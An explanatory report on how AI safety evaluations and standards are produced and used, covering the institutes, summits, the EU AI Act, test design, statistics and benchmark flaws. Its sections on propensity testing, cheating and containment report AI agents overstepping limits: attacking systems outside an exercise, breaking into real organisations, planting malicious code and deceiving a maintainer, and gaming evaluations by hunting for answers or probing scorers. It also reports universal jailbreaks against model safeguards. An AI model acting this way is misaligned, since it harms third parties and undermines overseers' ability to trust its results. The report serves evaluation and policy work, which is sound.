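# Testing, evaluation and standards for AI safety: who produces them and how policy uses them

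## What AI safety tests and standards are, and how the work began

AI safety testing means giving an artificial intelligence system planned tasks to find out whether it behaves dangerously or unreliably. AI safety standards are documents that set out how to run such tests, or what a system and its maker have to achieve. Companies such as OpenAI and Google, government institutes in London and Washington, non-profit groups and standards committees all do parts of this work, most of it since 2023. The European Union has written testing duties into law, while the US federal government relies largely on voluntary arrangements.

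Car crash testing shows how a test, a standard and a law differ. In the test, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier at a fixed speed and measures the forces on the dummies inside. A technical standard specifies the speed, the barrier, the dummies and the injury limits, so that two laboratories can test the same car and get comparable results. A law then forbids the sale of cars that fail. Any one of these can exist without the others. A standard that no law or contract mentions is only advice. If a law requires cars to be "safe" without naming a test, the courts have to decide what "safe" means.

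An AI evaluation is a planned test of a model or system that should support a stated conclusion about it, for example that a chatbot gives an amateur no more help with a nerve agent than a search engine does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Red teaming is an open-ended attempt by people or programs to make a system fail or cause harm. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gives the official American definition of red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Red teaming can prove that a flaw exists, but finding none proves little, because a better team might have found one.

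A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or terms. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses the phrase more narrowly, for the process of showing that a "high-risk" AI system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The system's maker can sometimes do this itself. An audit always involves a party other than the developer, who checks against stated criteria and reaches a finding. The auditor may visit the developer and review its test records instead of running tests.

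### The model and the system built on it

Many AI tests examine a model rather than the whole system built around it, much like testing a car's engine rather than the whole car. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for today's neural networks, the model consists of the architecture (the arrangement of calculations) and the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It defines the system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. A company may also add hidden instructions, content filters, a search tool or a store of documents, and each of these can change what the user gets.

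Official texts do not distinguish clearly between AI systems and AI models. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". The AI Act, for example, defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. Most of the official definitions derive from documents of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, whose own definitions changed over time.

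The distinction between a model and the system built on it determines what a test result covers. A model may decline to write obscene material when its developer tests it alone, but write it in another firm's application, where added instructions prompt it to. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case, AlienChat, in which a Chinese court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene materials because it found that components of the system outside the underlying model had elicited the behaviour. A test of the model alone would not have covered those components.

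A system's test result can also mislead about the model inside it. The system may pass because its filters catch harmful answers, but anyone who obtains the model without the filters can get those answers. The 2023 US executive order, published in the Federal Register, covered this case by defining a model with dangerous abilities as a "dual-use foundation model" even if its provider had added safeguards. A similar problem arose when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change. A usable test report therefore has to state which version of the model was tested, and with which instructions, filters and tools.

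### From guidance to law, 2023 and 2024

The first document in this history is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department, and the framework is voluntary for organisations that design, deploy or use AI. Congress had directed NIST to develop it. The drafting took 18 months, and ChatGPT was public for only the last two.

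On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to publish reports on significant new models and to conduct internal and external red teaming for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, for bias, and for a model's capacity to copy itself. These promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. According to the broadcaster KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of the firms already ran their own red teams, but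 their joint promise to let outside experts test models before release was new. Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, called the package "a bridge to where we need to go".

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the source of the American definitions above, which made "standardized evaluations" of AI systems a federal aim. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A 2026 order from the Trump administration brings back testing before release on different terms. GovCIO Media reports that it calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for cybersecurity evaluations, and that it bars agencies from turning the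 framework into a licence requirement.

Two days after Biden signed the executive order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the declaration. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies attended a smaller session on testing, in which China did not take part. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants acknowledged that developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test as well. At the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States also announced an institute, housed at NIST. That institute became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

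At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made a more exacting promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories now included Samsung, the French firm Mistral AI and the Chinese firm Zhipu. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution could keep the risk below them. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

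The EU's AI Act, a binding law, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) explains that the Act bans a few uses such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, imposes labelling duties for chatbots, and places no obligations on systems such as spam filters. Rules for general-purpose models followed a year later. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

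In November 2024 the government institutes met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the EU as first members. (In December 2025 the members gave it a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science.) They brought the results of their first joint test. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) reports that experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, one kind of made-up answer, and performance across languages. The exercise was a trial of testing methods and did not cover weapons or loss of control. It showed that small differences in how testers work can change the result.

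### Why policy turned to testing

Product law usually starts from what a product is for. The EU's AI Act does this in places. Article 3 defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies. This definition works for software that sorts job applications, because an inspector can test it on applications. It works poorly for a general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes computer code and answers questions about chemistry, because the provider cannot list everything that customers will do with it. Officials who worry about such a model therefore have to ask what it can do, whatever its intended purpose.

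AI developers have to test a trained model to find out what it has learned. They choose the data, the architecture and the amount of computation, but they cannot work out from those choices what the model will learn, in the way an engineer can calculate from drawings whether a bridge will carry a lorry. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

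Most of the people who could test the models worked for the companies that sold them, and governments had few measurements of their own. The institutes were a response to this. TIME reports that the UK and US set them up to give their governments the technical capacity to evaluate advanced models. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU acknowledged that policy needed a reliable and reproducible body of evidence, which suggests that they did not yet have one.

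Governments can be criticised for relying on a science that hardly existed, and the documents of the time partly concede this. The companies' commitments to the White House describe model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Bletchley session on testing called it a complex technical challenge. In the governments' defence, the alternatives in 2023 were to wait or to legislate on guesswork, and tests improve once somebody has to run them. That seems a good reason to start testing, but a much weaker one for letting a pass mark decide whether a model is safe, and the early documents move too easily from the first to the second.

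### Who produces the tests and the rules

By the end of 2024 five kinds of body shared the work. Their incomes differ, and so does the force of what they publish.

| Kind of body | What it produces | Who pays | Must anyone obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (UK AISI, CAISSI) | Evaluations of new models, testing methods, advice to officials | Taxpayers | Generally no; developers mostly give access by agreement |
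| Standards organisation (ISO worldwide; CEN and CENELEC in Europe) | Technical standards | Members' fees, sales of documents, some public money; employers pay for many experts' time | Only where a law or contract calls for the standard |
| Company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Tests of its own models, safety frameworks, reports at release | The company | Its staff, under company policy; outsiders can enforce it only with a law or contract behind them |
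| Independent evaluator (METR and Apollo Research, both non-profit in origin; commercial auditors) | Outside evaluations, audits, research on methods | Grants, clients' fees, government contracts | No, unless a law gives the finding effect |
| Industry consortium (Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons) | Shared benchmarks, good-practice papers, research funding | Member companies, sometimes with charitable foundations | No; members adopt the results by choice |

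The right-hand column of the table has almost no "yes" entries. Legislatures and regulators create the obligations, and the table omits them because they seldom design tests. The institutes accept this division. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations" in its founding mission statement. The EU connects the two roles through notified bodies, which are outside assessors with a formal role under the AI Act. As for the column on money, the developer knows a model best and pays for much of its testing, and even money for independent research can come partly from the industry. According to NIST, the AI Safety Fund, which pledged $1 million in San Francisco for research on synthetic content, is a collaboration between leading developers and philanthropic partners.

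### From a test to a rule

A minister may want to know whether a new model makes it easier for an amateur to produce a dangerous virus. Someone first has to turn that question into an evaluation by choosing the tasks, the scoring method and the version of the model to test. The result might be that the model answers 70 per cent of a set of laboratory questions correctly. That score is of little use to the minister until someone judges how much risk it implies, given what amateurs can already find elsewhere and what the questions left out. For other laboratories to reach the same result, a standards body has to write down the method. A legislature can then require developers to follow it, and an official has to decide, given a result, whether to permit a release, restrict it or ask for stronger safeguards.

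In practice, a law can come before the standards it relies on. The EU passed the AI Act while leaving much of the technical detail to standards that did not yet exist. The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that the standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national arrangements for checking conformity with them.

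## How a safety evaluation is carried out

The evaluation is the only step between a minister's question and a rule that produces new evidence about the model. It usually tests one of three things, which are capability (whether the model can do something harmful), propensity (whether it does harmful things that nobody requested) and safeguards (whether a user can get past the measures that stop it from helping with harm). A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so the claim that it "passed its safety tests" means little unless we know which kind they were.

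### Capability, propensity and safeguards

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published six months before Britain launched its institute, distinguishes a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-attack, persuasion and weapons acquisition. As a rule of thumb, it proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. The paper counts resistance to malicious users among a model's propensities, but testers now tend to treat it separately, and UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025.

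The early capability tests found that models were fairly weak. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) says the best models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues published tests of Gemini models in five areas. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, lists these as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model copying itself and acquiring resources), self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

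In a capability test, the tester tells the model to do a harmful task and removes whatever might stop it, often including the developer's filters, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI directed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

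A propensity test measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. UK AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a security exercise inside a simulation and watched whether it attacked software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (getting harmful code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after UK AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. Astra might well have attacked less often if the reply had been "no".

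OpenAI got a more favourable result for the same model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it counted roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour from Astra as from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, since a model has much less reason to attack anything during everyday coding than during a hard security exercise. A propensity rate describes a model's behaviour in a particular situation, so testers have to try several situations. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, tested four Claude models in two. In one, the models had an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and in the other they took over work in which the sabotage had already begun.

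Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse and filtering its answers. Testers leave them switched on and try to get harmful help, as a malicious user would. UK AISI's red team measured how long it took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The team could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Hours of expert effort are a reasonable measure of a safeguard's strength as long as attackers work by hand, but in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

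### Choosing the harm and the tasks

Before choosing tasks, the tester has to state what the harm is and who would cause it. For The Last Ones, the harm is the takeover of a company's network by an attacker who already has access to it and can use a model in the attack. If the concern is instead an amateur with a virus, the tester needs to know how much better people do with the model than without it, which requires a trial with human participants. France's evaluation institute recommends an even earlier step, identifying the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

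UK AISI first tested models on simpler tasks than a whole network. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a string of characters that the testers have hidden in a computer system, usually by exploiting one or two weaknesses. The institute moved on from public challenges of this kind because they lacked realism and complexity and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders do, according to a summary of a talk by UK AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). They were also becoming too easy. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts.

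The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or programs can practise attacks. The full attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A model therefore has to combine many skills and recover from its mistakes, whereas a capture-the-flag challenge tests skills one at a time.

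The range also has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Failures need to be interpreted with the same care, because when each task depends on the one before it, a model that fails early can't show what it could have done later. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, UK AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment.

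### Access, tools and effort

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it attack a network, testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. The testers also decide whether the agent can reach the internet, which software it has, and where in the network it starts.

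A mistake in setting up a test can change what it measures. In December 2026 UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a harder range. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as saying that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, though no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but is much weaker evidence of how they would get in. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

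Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and much of it is letting the model work for longer. Testers measure this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and each run stops when its token budget is spent. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual, in some cases a thousand times larger. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long to keep in view, and submit new answers after a failure. Scores on several benchmarks, including the cyber ones, kept rising well past the budgets that published evaluations normally allow, and newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress more with each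 generation of models.

A token cap can make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. In UK AISI's set of narrower challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the cap, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute still uses the low cap to track progress over time, because without it the newest models succeed so often that it cannot measure the difference between them.

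Testing a model with a budget of 100 million tokens may exaggerate the danger if few criminals can afford that many. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across the whole range of budgets, since results at large budgets are informative about well-funded attackers and those at small budgets about everyone else. That seems right, though large budgets are getting cheaper. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

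### Running and scoring

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. When UK AISI ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones ten times, the model took over the whole network in three runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps gives more information about each expensive run than recording only pass or fail, although a partial takeover may be worth little to an attacker.

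In May the institute published results for a later version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

A program can check whether an agent has reached a step in a range, but open-ended answers are harder to score. For the medical benchmark in their study, McFadyen and colleagues had a second language model grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. This is fast, but it adds the grader's errors to those of the model being tested.

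Testers also have to check how the model got its result. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the scoring software. Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated did not reliably reveal it. Staff therefore read the transcripts before UK AISI publishes a capability score, and to the best of the institute's knowledge, none of its published results involved successful cheating.

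### What ten runs can show

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview doubled the score of the older one, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Whether it is really better depends on how much such scores vary by chance. The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically lies from the true one, the rate that would emerge over a very large number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a success rate p over n independent trials:

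SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) = 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, which gives a range of 2 to 58 per cent. A method for calculating such intervals should produce one that contains the true rate about 95 times out of 100.

This simple version assumes a large number of trials and works badly with ten. When a model succeeds every time, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though failure were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. For every possible true rate, it uses the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

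( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

| Successful runs | Observed rate | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 30% | 14.5 points | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint, May 2026) | 60% | 15.5 points | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 4.6 points | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 (hypothetical) | 60% | 4.9 points | 50% to 69% |

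The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so a true rate of 45 per cent for each would fit both results. But two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, so testing the difference directly is better. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, shows that two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The doubled score is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

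Small samples are enough to tell models apart when the difference between them is large. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76 to 100 per cent. Closer comparisons require more runs, which are sometimes affordable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, a hundred runs on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, though someone would also have to review the transcripts.

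In propensity tests, the tester often hopes to see no bad behaviour, but seeing none does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a model behaves badly in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, the model could fail about 30,000 times if customers ran it a million times in similar conditions. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

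All these formulas assume that the trials are independent, and in AI evaluations they often are not. Reading-comprehension benchmarks, for example, ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between scores within each group:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

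Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If questions in a group always succeed or fail together, each group counts as a single observation. Miller applied the formula to DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

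The Last Ones is an extreme case of clustering, because all ten runs took place on one network. The interval from 11 to 60 per cent therefore applies only to Mythos Preview's success on that network. The Last Ones is a sample of one small company network, so further runs on it cannot show how often the model would succeed on such networks in general. Miller makes a similar point about repeated answers to the same questions. In his worked example, collecting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it.

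Testers can compare two models more precisely, without adding questions, by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired scores gives half the variance of an unpaired comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends his approach to more than two models, and *evalci* (2026) describes free software for the calculations. The statistical methods are not new, but few evaluators have used them.

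### Reporting the result

A report should give the model's version, filters and tools, as well as the token budget, the number of runs and the margin of error. The two scores for Mythos Preview show why naming the model is not enough. The number of runs matters too, because one success in ten runs changes the score by ten percentage points. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, whereas UK AISI's May 2026 post reports 3.

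Publishing an evaluation in full is risky because its tasks can end up in the training data of later models, and a detailed account of a dangerous test could help an attacker. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should disclose an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related questions and successful jailbreaks. Outsiders can then judge whether the method was sound, but they cannot repeat the test and have to trust the evaluator about what was withheld.

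### Keeping tests away from real systems

An evaluation of hacking ability gives a capable agent hacking tools and a difficult goal. In 2026 several agents being tested pursued such goals on real systems. In July Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal hacking tests. Also in July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during its own tests, because a faulty set-up had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security lists all three cases among unsanctioned actions by AI systems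 during testing.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

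UK AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools, so no agent had to break out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also interfered with outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed. Some used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on a public site. The runs were therefore not independent, and 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

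Containment means limiting in advance what an agent can reach, so that safety does not depend on the agent behaving well. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access, is building monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. For its work on Astra and other cyber models, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

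These restrictions could make a test less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access. For Zero Energy, UK AISI gave the models no internet access, and both Astra models still completed every uninterrupted run, so isolation did not hide their ability. Propensity tests are harder to contain without changing the behavior they are meant to measure. A test of whether an agent would attack outsiders has to include outsiders it could attack, and if these are simulated, the agent may detect this and behave differently.

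## Why a test result can mislead

Running a test more times reduces sampling error, but it does not help if the test measures the wrong property or the answers were in the model's training data. Some faults overstate a model's danger and others understate it, so a policymaker cannot correct for them just by adding a safety margin.

### Measuring the wrong property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than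 like other bias benchmarks do. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so an apparent reduction in bias may only mean that the new model reasons better.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such weaknesses across the research literature. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model reduced them further to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

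Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, because researchers do not agree on what "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half of the papers (53.4 per cent) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

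These counts depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so it is better evidence about academic benchmarks than about the tests that governments now rely on.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers precisely define the property they want to test, measure its components separately, control for unrelated skills and explain why the tasks represent that property. Applying this to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics but want more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. In safety testing, someone similarly reads a score too broadly when they treat a virology quiz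 as a measure of whether a model could help an amateur grow a virus.

A designer can also check validity with data. If several benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order, and tests of a different property should rank them differently. Desai and colleagues checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they analysed. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed with each other. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. The researchers do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly designed, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently. But if a regulator asks only for "a bias test", the developer can choose one on which its model scores well.

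### Safety scores that follow general ability

A more capable model tends to do better on any test with right answers, including many called safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks into one general score for each model. This score correlated strongly with the models' results on many safety benchmarks. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety score rise and present a gain in general ability as progress in safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to aim for improvements that they can separate empirically from gains in general ability.

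However, a correlation between a safety score and ability is not always a defect. A model that knows more medicine gives false medical advice less often, which makes its users safer. The score misleads when someone uses it as evidence that safety work succeeded, or that a model will stay safe as it becomes more capable.

The later results from Desai and colleagues partly support the criticism. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Scores for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, did not follow general ability, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The criticism therefore applies to particular benchmarks rather than to safety testing as a whole. A simple remedy is to compare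 a new model with others of similar general ability. If they typically score 79 on an honesty test and the new model scores 80, its safety training has probably added very little.

### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review every candidate problem.

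OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that serious faults remained in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems audited. At least six engineers examined each problem, and all 138 were ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, for instance because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

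The audited problems were the ones that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16 per cent. If none of those 82 could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

Some models had a test's questions or answers in their training data, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns. Each of them reproduced the original repair or exact details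 of the description for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. The audit does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test of safeguards, it could instead hide a danger, because a model that has learned to refuse the published prompts may still comply when the same request is worded differently.

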